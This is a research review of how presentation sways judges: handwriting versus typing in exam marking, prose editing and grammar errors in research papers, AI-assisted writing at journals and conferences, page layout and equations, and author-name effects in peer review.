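Most of this research took place when typing was still unusual in schools, so teachers may have taken type as the mark of a final draft. A teacher whose students type everything has no reason to do so. Errors, however, should remain easier to see in type even as typing becomes normal.

Lestari (2024), in *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?*, reviewed 47 studies from 1990 to 2021 for Cambridge University Press & Assessment. On marker bias, seven of the studies found higher scores for handwritten versions and two found no meaningful difference. In one of the seven, on an English-language test, the gap was larger for scripts with poor handwriting, the reverse of what the legibility experiments would suggest. Bad handwriting may have hidden language errors, which count heavily in such a test. The result is another reason not to transcribe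 only the messiest scripts.

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments*, Canz, Hoffmann and Kania (2020) had trained raters score 430 essays by German students in grades 9 and 10, both in the original handwriting and as typed transcripts. The transcripts scored about 0.1 scale points higher on both content and style. The effect size of 0.21 is not directly comparable with −0.48 because it is standardized by the SD of the differences between each essay's two scores. The size of the effect varied with the quality of the text, the number of grammar errors and the genre. The raters judged spelling, grammar and punctuation separately from content and style, which may have kept errors from affecting the other scores, though Canz and colleagues did not test this.

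In another recent study, 27 raters scored 29 translations in handwritten and word-processed form. The average ratings were similar, but raters disagreed more when scoring on paper, where legibility affected them. Scoring on a screen probably makes little difference in itself. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) found no effect of showing essays on screen instead of on paper, but they did find another slight advantage for handwriting.

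Guapacha-Chamorro and Chaves-Varón (2024), in *Scoring and Consequential Validity Evidence of Computer- and Paper-Based Writing Tests*, still found the penalty for typed texts. Like the ETS researchers, they typed up handwritten texts and copied typed ones by hand, using the work of 38 university students of English. Three lecturers gave higher scores to the handwritten versions, particularly for organization and language use. This shows that the penalty can still occur, but three lecturers are too few to tell us much about how common it is.

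Format can also bias individual graders even when it makes no difference on average. For *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, Karimi had ten people and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, score 75 exam essays in both typed and handwritten form. Preliminary results showed no significant overall difference. Yet seven of the ten people had a statistically significant bias related to format, and 27 essays had significantly different scores in the two versions. All ten said they preferred typed essays, but some favored handwritten ones when scoring. GPT-4 was generally consistent, although format affected its scores on particular criteria.

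It therefore no longer seems safe to assume a general penalty of half an SD. It is too early to attribute the change to familiarity with typing, because the newer studies also differ from the older ones in language, scoring guide and training, and nobody seems to have repeated one of the original experiments with today's teachers. Karimi's results suggest that when only one person marks a student's paper, the format could still raise or lower the score a lot, depending on the marker.

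Exam boards will face this problem as long as some students type and others write by hand. England's exam regulator is studying a move to on-screen exams. Its evidence review, *On-screen assessment and mode effects* (Dodds, El Masri and Stratton, 2025), reports that typed answers tend to be longer, with better grammar and fewer spelling errors. A board that compares average marks could therefore miss a penalty for typing, because the better quality of the typed answers could offset it. To detect the penalty, the board would need to have some of the same answers marked in both formats.

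## Writing quality and the judgment of research papers

The prose of a research paper can sway the colleagues who judge it. In *Writing Matters*, one of the more careful tests of this, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) arranged editing for 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand. They then had economists judge the papers with and without the edits.

### Thirty papers by PhD students

Only four of the students were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper. One reorganized it, the other then polished the sentences, and the student checked that the meaning had not changed.

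Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists each judged ten different papers, five edited and five in the original version. Nobody saw both versions of a paper or knew about the editing, and only six of the economists guessed at the end that the study was about writing. The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 SD better written. The economists judged the papers as they would for a journal or conference, and their ratings changed as follows (the intervals follow from the paper's standard errors):

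| Economists' judgment | Change with editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 SD | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 points | 3.0 to 13.9 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | +4.1 points | 0.0 to 8.1 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | −5.1 points | −12.0 to 1.8 |
| Quality of the writing | +0.20 SD | −0.02 to 0.41 |

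The economists used sliders to estimate what they would do, so the percentages don't reflect real decisions. But they are consistent with the effect size. If a paper has a 59% chance of acceptance, as the originals did, an increase of 0.2 SD should add about 8 percentage points. The same increase would add fewer points at a more selective conference.

The economists thought the writing improved by only 0.20 SD, a third of the gain that the writing experts saw. Their opinion of the paper as a whole rose by just as much. They may have perceived some of the improvement in writing as better research, as the fluency account predicts, but the intervals are too wide to be confident of this.

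Feld and colleagues also report that editing helped poorly written papers most. Writing experts rated the edited versions 1.04 SD higher than the originals in the worse-written half and 0.17 SD higher in the better-written half. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the same experts' ratings of the originals determined each paper's half. A paper that happened to get three harsh readers was more likely to end up in the worse half, and its edited version, which went to other readers, would have tended to score higher even if the editors had changed nothing. The economists' ratings weren't used to sort the papers, so they are a fairer test. Economists rated the edited versions 0.29 SD higher in the worse half and 0.12 SD higher in the better half, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

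Lines and Ross worked for the consultancy that did the editing, so they had an interest in the result. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit how much that interest could have affected the findings.

### Four and a half minutes per paper

The instructions suggested eight minutes for each paper, enough to read the abstract and introduction and skim the rest, but the economists took a median of 4.5 minutes. That is a realistic amount of time for a conference committee, or for a journal editor deciding whether to send a paper to reviewers. A reviewer who spends several hours on a paper will find the main result even if the introduction buries it, so the effect could be smaller in full peer review. But it could persist if reviewers form an opinion on the first page and read the rest in light of it.

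The short reading time also makes it harder to say whether the editing changed only the presentation. The editors made sure that the abstract gave the research question, the method and the main findings. They gave the motivation, results and contribution separate paragraphs in the introduction, and moved the main results to the start of the results section. The data and analysis stayed the same, but someone who read for 4.5 minutes probably learned more about the research from the edited version. An economist who rated that version higher may therefore have been responding to better information rather than showing bias.

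Some of the edits came closer to changing the claims. The editors cut phrases like "all else equal" and "I would argue" where they seemed unnecessary, but removing a qualification makes a claim slightly stronger. The students had instructions to preserve the content, and Feld and colleagues checked that the students had done so.

The edited papers could therefore have scored higher because they were more pleasant to read, because readers found the results sooner, or because an author who makes few mistakes seems more competent. The writing experts' ratings don't distinguish these explanations, since they improved by similar amounts for ease of reading (0.53 SD), ease of finding the key message (0.58) and freedom from mistakes (0.67). A third version of each paper, with the new structure but mostly the old sentences, might have helped distinguish them. Such a version must have existed, because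 one editor finished the structure before the other started on the sentences. If economists had judged it too, the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from reorganizing the paper.

Feld and colleagues doubt that reviewers should ignore writing quality even if they could. They consider it part of a paper's quality, because clear writing helps other scientists, policy makers and the public understand the ideas. That is a good reason to count it when deciding what to publish, but a weaker one when a committee is choosing the student with the best research idea, since someone else can fix the prose later.

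### When simpler prose scored lower

An older experiment points the other way. The idea for *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) came from "Dr. Fox", an actor who gave a lecture of meaningless double talk to 55 psychiatrists, educators and other professionals. They found it clear and stimulating. Armstrong wondered whether management researchers could likewise gain prestige by writing things their colleagues did not understand.

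He simplified the conclusions of four published articles, including one of his own, by cutting words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. He also wrote harder-to-read versions of two of the conclusions. Thirty-two faculty members from three American business schools read one version of each conclusion and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

| Subject of the article | Simpler version | Original | Harder version |
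|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments in mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The simpler version of each passage scored lowest, averaging 0.8 points below the original. But the harder versions also scored below the originals, so greater obscurity did not consistently impress people more. Any rewriting may have lowered scores, as copying did in the essay experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Comparing the two kinds of rewritten passage with each other allows for this, and the harder versions scored 0.4 points higher than the simpler ones. The article on queues accounts for more than half of the total loss from simplifying. Armstrong found "only modest support" for the idea, given so few readers and passages.

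The amount of simplification may explain why he and Feld and colleagues got opposite results. Armstrong measured difficulty with the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Armstrong's simpler versions lowered the average reading-difficulty score from 15.5 to 9.0, far below even the easiest management journals. The New Zealand editors lowered the average introduction's score from 15.3 to 14.7 on a similar scale. A professor could easily welcome the editors' changes and find Armstrong's versions childish. Armstrong's readers also saw only a conclusion, so they had little besides the style by which to judge the researchers' competence.

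In a more recent experiment, researchers rewrote ten abstracts from an orthopedic journal in technical, scientific, promotional and dispassionate styles, then showed 125 surgeons with reviewing experience one version of each. The surgeons rated the technical versions highest and the promotional versions lowest. Jargon seems to have swayed them, which is closer to Armstrong's result than to Feld and colleagues'. But promotional abstracts also make bigger claims, so the surgeons may have marked them down for their content.

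Style explained only 2.7% of the variance in the surgeons' recommendations, but a style one SD better than average would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 57%. Both figures come from an estimate that the effects of different styles on the log-odds of acceptance have a variance of 0.09, or an SD of 0.3. Raising the log-odds by 0.3 multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The resulting increase from 50% to 57% is almost the same as a lift of 0.2 SD. The estimate is rough because there were only four styles, and the 95% interval for the improved chance runs from about 54% to 66%.

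### Errors in grammar

Grammar mistakes make a cleaner test than style, because a researcher can add them without moving the results or changing the strength of a claim. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) prepared two versions of four abstracts on language and speech disorders. One version was in standard academic English. They made the other by having the text translated into Chinese and back, then correcting any changes in content. For example, "Much research has focused on" became "much of the research focused on". They asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of each abstract as if reviewing it for a conference.

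They had planned to swap the versions between two groups, as Greifeneder and colleagues did with handwriting. Because of an error in the online survey, one group saw two abstracts in each kind of English and the other saw all four in standard English. Of the 102 people who responded, only 53 rated any abstracts and 37 rated all of them.

Non-standard English received lower ratings in the main analysis (p = 0.048). The estimate implies that it cut the odds of a higher rating by about three quarters, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 1% to one of 93%. The result also depended on which data they used:

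- Among people who rated all four abstracts, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).
- It was not significant for the two abstracts that appeared in both versions (p = 0.21). One of them clearly did worse in non-standard English and the other did not.
- The analysis they consider most suitable checks whether those two abstracts did worse, relative to the other two, only in the group that saw them in non-standard English. They did (p = 0.033), but this analysis was not part of the original plan.

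Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the effects "statistically inconclusive", which seems right. They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well. But teachers mark essays down for grammar errors even when they are supposed to judge the content, so it would be surprising if reviewers never did the same. The experiment is mostly useful as a design to repeat with more people, preferably at a real conference, as Politzer-Ahles and colleagues recommend.

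### What prose signals now that AI can write it

Careful prose used to take effort, and a researcher who took trouble over the writing might also have taken trouble over the research. Prose was therefore a useful clue to the quality of the research, at least for a hurried reader. If writing quality and research quality have a correlation of 0.3, a paper whose prose is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have research that is 0.3 standard deviations above average. A language model can write polished prose about good and bad research alike, which should push the correlation toward zero.

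Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in papers posted on three large preprint servers, which host research before peer review. To identify AI-assisted papers, they compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had rewritten. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is roughly

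207 − 1.02 × (average words per sentence) − 0.85 × (syllables per 100 words)

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means easier text. The score falls by about five points if the average sentence grows from 20 words to 25, or if the text gains six syllables per 100 words. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so nonsense in short words counts as easy. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the score's sign to measure complexity, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality.

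The writing in AI-assisted papers was more complex on all three servers. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It also appeared when Kusumegi and colleagues measured promotional language instead of complexity.

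They cite Feld and colleagues as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with scientific merit, but in that experiment, versions that were slightly easier to read got higher ratings. Both results can be true, as with Oppenheimer's findings on long words. Good researchers may write more complex papers, perhaps because they work on harder problems, while readers would still prefer a simpler version of the same paper.

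Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Their data only partly fit this conclusion, because reviewers gave such papers lower scores and so cannot have been fooled very often. Publication decisions and review scores also come from people who read the prose, so if reviewers dislike text that sounds like AI, complex AI-assisted papers would do worse even when the research is equally good. The study is also correlational, and its detector misses AI text that authors have edited heavily.

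The reversal may simply reflect how much of the writing the authors left to AI. If models write more complex prose than researchers do, the most complex AI-assisted papers will tend to be those with the least human work. This link between complexity and human work does not exist among papers written without AI.

### AI writing at one journal

*Organization Science*, a management journal, has data that fit this explanation. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analyzed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram, an AI detector, to score each abstract from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and papers with AI-assisted abstracts accounted for the increase. The average Flesch score of the abstracts fell by 1.28 SD between January 2021 and January 2026. The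 papers submitted after ChatGPT's release fared as follows:

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Average readability (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

AI prose was less readable but not worse in every way. It had longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns made from verbs, all of which the New Zealand editors tried to remove. But it gave more specifics and used less passive voice and hedging, which the editors had also tried to reduce.

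Readability explains little of the difference in rejections. After Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for it, papers with fully AI-written abstracts were still 27 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review than papers with fully human-written ones. An improvement of one standard deviation in readability was associated with a reduction of only about 3 points. Weaker research is the obvious explanation for the rest, and authors with weak papers may rely on AI the most.

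A comparison of papers by the same author supports this, because the AI score no longer had a significant effect on the decision, while readability still did. Much of the high rejection rate therefore seems to come from which authors use AI heavily rather than from how editors respond to the text. But the comparison depends on authors who submitted papers with different AI scores, so it may have been too imprecise to detect a moderate penalty.

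AI also did not seem to help the authors who might expect to gain most from it. Papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not the native language had a 32-point higher chance of rejection without review, and AI use did not reduce the gap. The study compared different papers, not versions of the same one, so AI might still improve a given paper's chances.

Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors recognized AI text and rejected papers for that reason, but they did not test this. Neither of these two large studies was an experiment that gave editors different versions of the same paper. Such an experiment could show whether editors accept a paper more often in the author's own English, after human editing or after an AI rewrite.

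### AI style as a clue to the author's background

Some reviewers notice AI prose and draw conclusions about the author from it. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analyzed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken received lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it, after allowing for what reviewers wrote about the substance. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but reviewers can sometimes guess them from a preprint.

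ChatGPT can correct anyone's grammar, so it should have narrowed these gaps if language were the only problem. The gaps did narrow slightly after its release, but most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The exception was papers by authors in China, which reviewers no longer rated more harshly than others. Some reviewers may also have started using AI to write their reviews, so better English in the papers may not be the reason for the change.

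To find out why so little had changed, Lepp interviewed 14 people who had taken part in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. They said that before ChatGPT, they had taken missing plurals, wrong tenses and long sentences as signs that an author was not a native speaker, and some took this as a sign of weaker research. Now they looked for words like "delve", flowery language and repetition. One reviewer said that a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, partly because non-native speakers tend to use AI more. Another asked, "if you can't make your writing right, then how can I trust you?" She then realized that she had just described losing trust in authors for their grammar mistakes as well.

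Authors know reviewers do this. Several interviewees used ChatGPT to correct their English and then removed phrases that sounded like ChatGPT. One reviewer from China graded papers more harshly if he thought their authors were in China, and avoided the telltale phrases in his own papers.

Interviews with fourteen volunteers cannot show how common this is, and Lepp and Smith do not claim otherwise. But the interviews show how the penalty for non-standard English could persist after the errors are gone. A reviewer who lowers a score because of bad grammar may be reacting to the effort of reading it, but one who lowers it because the author is probably foreign will still do so if other clues in the text suggest this, even when authors' names are hidden.

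Style could still sometimes be a useful cue. At *Organization Science*, papers that used AI heavily tended to be weaker. But a reviewer who relies on style will also penalize a good researcher who needed help with English. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that as prose becomes less informative, editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would disadvantage the same researchers.

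### Language editing as a remedy

The experiment by Feld and colleagues, in which economists rated edited papers 0.2 SD higher, is fairly good evidence that editing helps the author who gets it. But editing doesn't make judges any less sensitive to writing, so they will be just as hard on the next unedited paper. When a conference has a fixed number of places, some edited papers will take places from unedited ones. If only well-funded authors can pay for editing, it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

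Feld and colleagues suggest free editing for researchers in developing countries and free online writing courses, which would direct help to people who now have less of it. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) quotes Lepp's objection that treating language tools as the solution puts the burden on authors and leaves the cause of reviewers' bias in place. The objection also applies to free editing, although authors with a deadline soon may reasonably prefer editing to waiting for reviewers' attitudes to change.

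A journal could go further and standardise the writing by editing every submission before review. *Organization Science* received about 1,350 submissions a year in the period studied, so editing each one for six hours would take about 8,000 hours a year, the work of four or five full-time editors. Most of that effort would go into papers that the journal then rejected.

AI could do the same job much more cheaply. If one model edited every paper, they would all have AI style, so reviewers could no longer use it as a clue to an author's background. Authors would have to check that the model had not changed their meaning, as the PhD students did with their human editors. Reviewers would also lose any useful information in the original prose, which might be considerable for heavily AI-written papers.

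Armstrong proposed a simpler rule in 1980. Journals would calculate a readability index for each submission, return the difficult papers for revision and publish the index with the article. Calculating the index for his own article took 50 minutes, and a computer now does it instantly. But an author can satisfy the formula by splitting sentences and choosing shorter words, without making the argument easier to follow.

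Ideally, the writing would influence reviewers less when they judge the research. Giving them a separate scale for the writing does not seem to be enough. The economists had one, and the scholars in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' experiment had one for clarity, yet the ratings of quality still differed between versions, although the result for the scholars is uncertain. More time might help. Lepp and Smith suspect that reviewers rely on clues about the author because they are in a hurry, and suggest testing ways to slow them down. One test would be to repeat the experiment on the 30 economics papers and give half of the economists an hour for each paper instead of a few minutes.

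## Typesetting, figures and equations in research papers

Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, trained an image classifier on pictures of computer-vision papers to find out how much their appearance alone could predict. The classifier could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones. How strongly this suggests that appearance sways reviewers depends largely on what counted as a bad paper.

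### A classifier that cannot read

Huang had no access to rejected conference papers, so the bad examples were 1,503 papers from workshops held alongside CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer-vision conferences. The good examples were 5,618 papers from the conferences themselves, from 2013 to 2018. Huang arranged the first eight pages of each paper in two rows of four and shrank the image to 224 by 224 pixels. Each page was then 56 pixels wide, too small for legible words, so the classifier had to rely on the shapes and colors of figures, tables and blocks of text.

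Huang trained the classifier on papers from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers from 2018. It classified 92% of them correctly, compared with the 80% that a rule would have achieved by labeling every paper a conference paper. At one setting, the classifier rejected half of the workshop papers and about four conference papers. At another, it rejected 75% of the workshop papers and 5% of the conference papers.

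Heat maps showed which parts of the pages most affected the classifier's decisions. In papers that the classifier rejected, these were often a partly empty last page or the top right corner of a first page without an illustration. In papers that it accepted, they were figures on the first page, detailed tables, equations and rows of colorful images. Huang also ran the classifier on *Deep Paper Gestalt* itself, and it rejected the paper with 97.4% confidence. He did not expect any conference to use the classifier.

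### Why prediction says little about reviewers

Good layout may accompany good research without influencing the judges, just as neat handwriting may accompany good essays, because researchers who take care over their figures may also take care over their experiments. Some visual differences are also differences in content, since a paper that reports more experiments needs more tables.

The labels are also a problem, because some workshop papers had never been submitted to the main conference and others had been accepted there too. Huang estimated that the classifier could have spared reviewers 1,115 bad submissions to CVPR in 2018, but the estimate assumes that rejected papers look like workshop papers.

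The images also came from published versions, which authors had time to polish after the decision, so some of the difference in appearance could be a result of acceptance. A classifier can detect even small traces of the outcome. When Huang left the header on the first page, accuracy rose to 100%, even though the header was barely visible in the shrunken images.

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, ran into the same problem with papers from ICLR, the machine-learning conference. For 2024, accepted papers were public only in their final versions, while rejected ones were still anonymous drafts. They covered up the authors' names and other clues, but their model remained suspiciously accurate for that year. The final versions also had a different layout, with the introduction starting at a different height on the page. They dropped 2024 and used pre-final versions of 24,888 papers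 from six other years. Half of these papers had been accepted.

They then trained models to predict the decision from different kinds of input. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reviewers disagree so often that, by a rough estimate from another conference, even an ideal model would be right only about 80% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy on recent ICLR papers |
|---|---|
| Simple counts, such as length and number of references | 61.1% |
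| Full text without figures | 66.0% |
| Images of the pages | 68.3% |
| All pages shrunk into one image | 66.1% |

In the shrunken images, the untrained version of the model could read only about 30% of the text, compared with 80% on full-size pages, yet accuracy fell by just 2.2 percentage points, so appearance probably helps to predict the decision. But predictions from page images were only 2.3 points more accurate than predictions from text, and some of that gain may come from the results shown in the figures. The papers also included changes authors made during the review, sometimes in colored text, so the images may contain clues to how the review was going. Konan and colleagues call it a conjecture that their model relies on a paper's overall look.

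### Tables, figures and equations at ICLR

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, looked at individual features in a collection of 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Software counted the tables, figures and equations in each PDF, up to a maximum of ten of each to limit counting errors. They compared these counts with reviewers' scores for novelty, which ICLR collected in 2022 and 2023, and for contribution, which it collected in 2025. The rank correlations were weak:

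| Number of | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Figures | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Equations | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.10, means that the number of tables accounts for about 1% of the variation in how papers rank on empirical novelty. The pattern is also what one would expect if reviewers judged content alone, because papers with new experimental results need tables to report them, while a paper whose main strength is a new idea may need fewer.

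The study's abstract links "balanced visual presentation" to acceptance, but its tests of tables, figures and equations use only the novelty and contribution scores. *PaperScorer* comes closer to testing the link with acceptance, using simple counts. A paper one standard deviation above average in references to figures per page had about 20% higher odds of acceptance at ICLR, after allowing for its length and several dozen other features. The increase for mathematical notation was about 6%.

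Jung and colleagues compared readability with acceptance. Up to 2023, accepted papers were very slightly easier to read. The correlation with acceptance was 0.02 for the Flesch score of reading ease and −0.03 for the fog index of difficulty. In 2024 and 2025 the signs reversed, to −0.09 and 0.16, although accepted papers now had shorter sentences. Jung and colleagues conclude that reviewers have come to prefer a professional but concise style. But about 40% of the papers in the later period are from 2024, for which accepted papers were public only in their final versions, so some of the reversal could come from comparing finished papers with drafts.

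These tests compare one feature at a time with the outcome. They do not control for a paper's topic, its authors' experience or its funding, all of which could affect both the layout and the research. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, yet they recommend that low-scoring papers include tables and equations. The data do not show that adding a table to a paper would raise its score.

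### A meaningless equation

Equations are the only feature in this section with a published randomized test. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults with self-reported postgraduate degrees (88% master's, 12% PhDs) through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among Torres Strait Islanders and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

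For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract. Half of the participants saw it in the first abstract and half in the second. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it (the intervals follow from the paper's standard deviations):

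| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall advantage is 0.22 standard deviations (SD) of the difference between each person's two ratings. In SDs of the ratings for a single abstract, it would be about 0.3 if the two ratings were unrelated, and closer to 0.2 if people who rated one abstract highly tended to rate the other highly too.

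The differences between fields were statistically significant (p = 0.006), but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not clearly mark the nonsense down. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training cannot evaluate the equation and are in awe of it, but training was not randomly assigned, so something else about the groups could explain the difference. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer.

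It is less certain that the equation itself was responsible. The extra sentence lengthened the abstract and told readers that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, which is a claim about content. Readers who could not check the model might reasonably have given the researchers credit for it. A third version with an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words would have helped separate the effect of the symbols from that of the claim.

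The participants were also not reviewers, and were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Most were probably judging research outside their own field. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the result comes from one sample and one equation. Eriksson cites a similar study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings made them more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

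### Fonts and software

The equivalent of the handwriting experiments would be to print the same paper in different layouts. This is easy to do, but few such experiments exist, and none seems to have used real reviewers.

*A matter of font type* (2015) reports one of the few tests of fonts, an online experiment in which 188 university students rated scientific abstracts that differed only in whether the font had serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters. The students read the abstracts without serifs faster but rated those with serifs better on every scale. A second study, with 187 participants, also suggested that people liked a text less when it was easier to read. The fluency account predicts the opposite. Russell and Tao's results also conflict with it, since raters gave high marks to text in a script font that they struggled to read. Students may expect a scientific text to have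 serifs, in which case familiarity would matter more than reading speed.

Academics also argue about whether to write papers in Microsoft Word or in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the author types commands and the software lays out the page. *An Efficiency Comparison of Document Preparation Systems Used in Academic Research* (Knauff and Nejasmic, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Forty researchers prepared texts in one program or the other, and the LaTeX users were slower and made more errors. The experiment did not test the effect on readers.

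In *Factors that influence perception of research quality*, James and Kjorstad (2024) preregistered a trial that would come much closer. They planned to email about 5,000 academic economists in early 2025 and show each of them one of six versions of a paper's cover page. The versions differed in whether the page came from Word or LaTeX and whether it had spelling or grammar errors. The economists would rate the research and say what they would recommend to an editor. James and Kjorstad also planned to check whether LaTeX users were harder on papers written in Word.

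No results from this trial seem to be public. If one in ten economists replied, each program would have about 250 respondents and the margin of error would be roughly 0.18 SD, so the trial could easily miss an effect the size of the one Feld and colleagues found for language editing. A cover page may also exaggerate the effect of typesetting, because readers have little else to judge by.

*Writing Papers in Economics Using Fake LaTeX* (2019) describes how to make a Word document look very much like a LaTeX one. If reviewers prefer LaTeX papers because the pages look better, the imitation should do just as well, but if they treat the software as a clue to an author's training, it should work only until they notice that the paper was written in Word.

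### A test with real reviewers

A conference could test whether layout itself sways reviewers by producing two versions of every submission from the same source files, with identical words, results and figures. One version would look like the papers that Huang's classifier accepted, with a figure on the first page and a full last page. The other would move the figure off the first page and leave white space on the last. Each paper's reviewers would be randomly assigned one of the two versions.

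The presentation effect would be the average difference between the scores for the two layouts, as in other matched-version experiments. No author would be at a disadvantage, since every paper would appear in both layouts. The conference would need to record scores before reviewers discussed the paper and noticed that their copies looked different.

Conferences have run experiments on this scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes one in which the machine-learning conference ICML randomly assigned reviewers to a stricter or looser policy on using AI, and 940 papers received reviews under both. If 940 papers each received one review in each layout, the margin of error would be about 0.09 SD, where the SD measures how much reviewers disagree about the same paper. Re-typesetting the papers is also feasible, since Konan and colleagues have recompiled more than 80,000 papers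 from their LaTeX source in anonymous form.

### What compulsory templates remove

Many conferences require a template that standardises part of a paper's appearance. It usually fixes the font, margins, columns and line spacing, and often comes with a page limit. If reviewers are prejudiced for or against particular fonts or Word's default layout, a template should remove most of the effect without anyone having to measure it.

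But all the papers in Huang's study followed the same conference style, and the classifier could still tell most of them apart. Authors using a template still decide how many figures to include, how colorful they are, where they go and how to design the tables. They can also adjust the spacing to fill exactly eight pages, which Huang describes as typical of well-polished papers. A template may even make such details more noticeable, because everything else looks the same.

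Standardising also has to happen before reviewers see the paper. *Econ Journal Watch* asks for submissions in Word or a similar format but doesn't require its house style until it has accepted the article. Published articles therefore look uniform, but referees may still see manuscripts in different styles. Standardising can also create extra work for authors. The economist Toda, who always uses LaTeX, found the file requirement burdensome and wrote a LaTeX style file for the journal.

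A conference could go further and lay out every paper itself, with its own rules for placing figures and designing tables. Reviewers would then no longer see how skillfully the authors had used the space. They would still see the figures, which they need to judge the results, and the equations. Eriksson's results suggest handling equations differently, by giving each mathematical paper at least one reviewer who can follow the mathematics.

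## Author names and other labels on research papers

Even if a template makes all papers look alike, reviewers may still see who wrote them. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters, using a finance paper by two authors from the same institute. One, Vernon Smith, had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. The other, Sabiou Inoua, was an early-career research associate with 42 citations.

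The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Each reviewer saw one author's name or none, never both. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations had no name on them, so they agreed to review before they knew whose paper it was:

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
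|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

The stakes are high because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it asks authors to revise. If reviewers' opinions of the paper are normally distributed, Smith's name raised them by about 0.7 SD compared with no name, and Inoua's lowered them by about 0.4 SD. As in most of the handwriting experiments, this SD measures disagreement about a single work, so the shifts would be somewhat smaller if measured against the SD of scores across a whole journal.

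The names also affected judgments that reviewers could have made from the text alone. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with just over a third of those who saw no name and nearly three fifths of those who saw Smith's.

### The limits of a single paper

These differences are large partly because of the paper that Huber and colleagues used. When no author was named, about half the reviewers recommended rejection, so a moderate change of opinion could change many recommendations. The name would matter less for a paper with an obvious error or an obviously important result. The size of the differences also reflects Smith's fame, which few senior researchers match. The two names may also have influenced reviewers by suggesting the authors' ethnicity or nationality.

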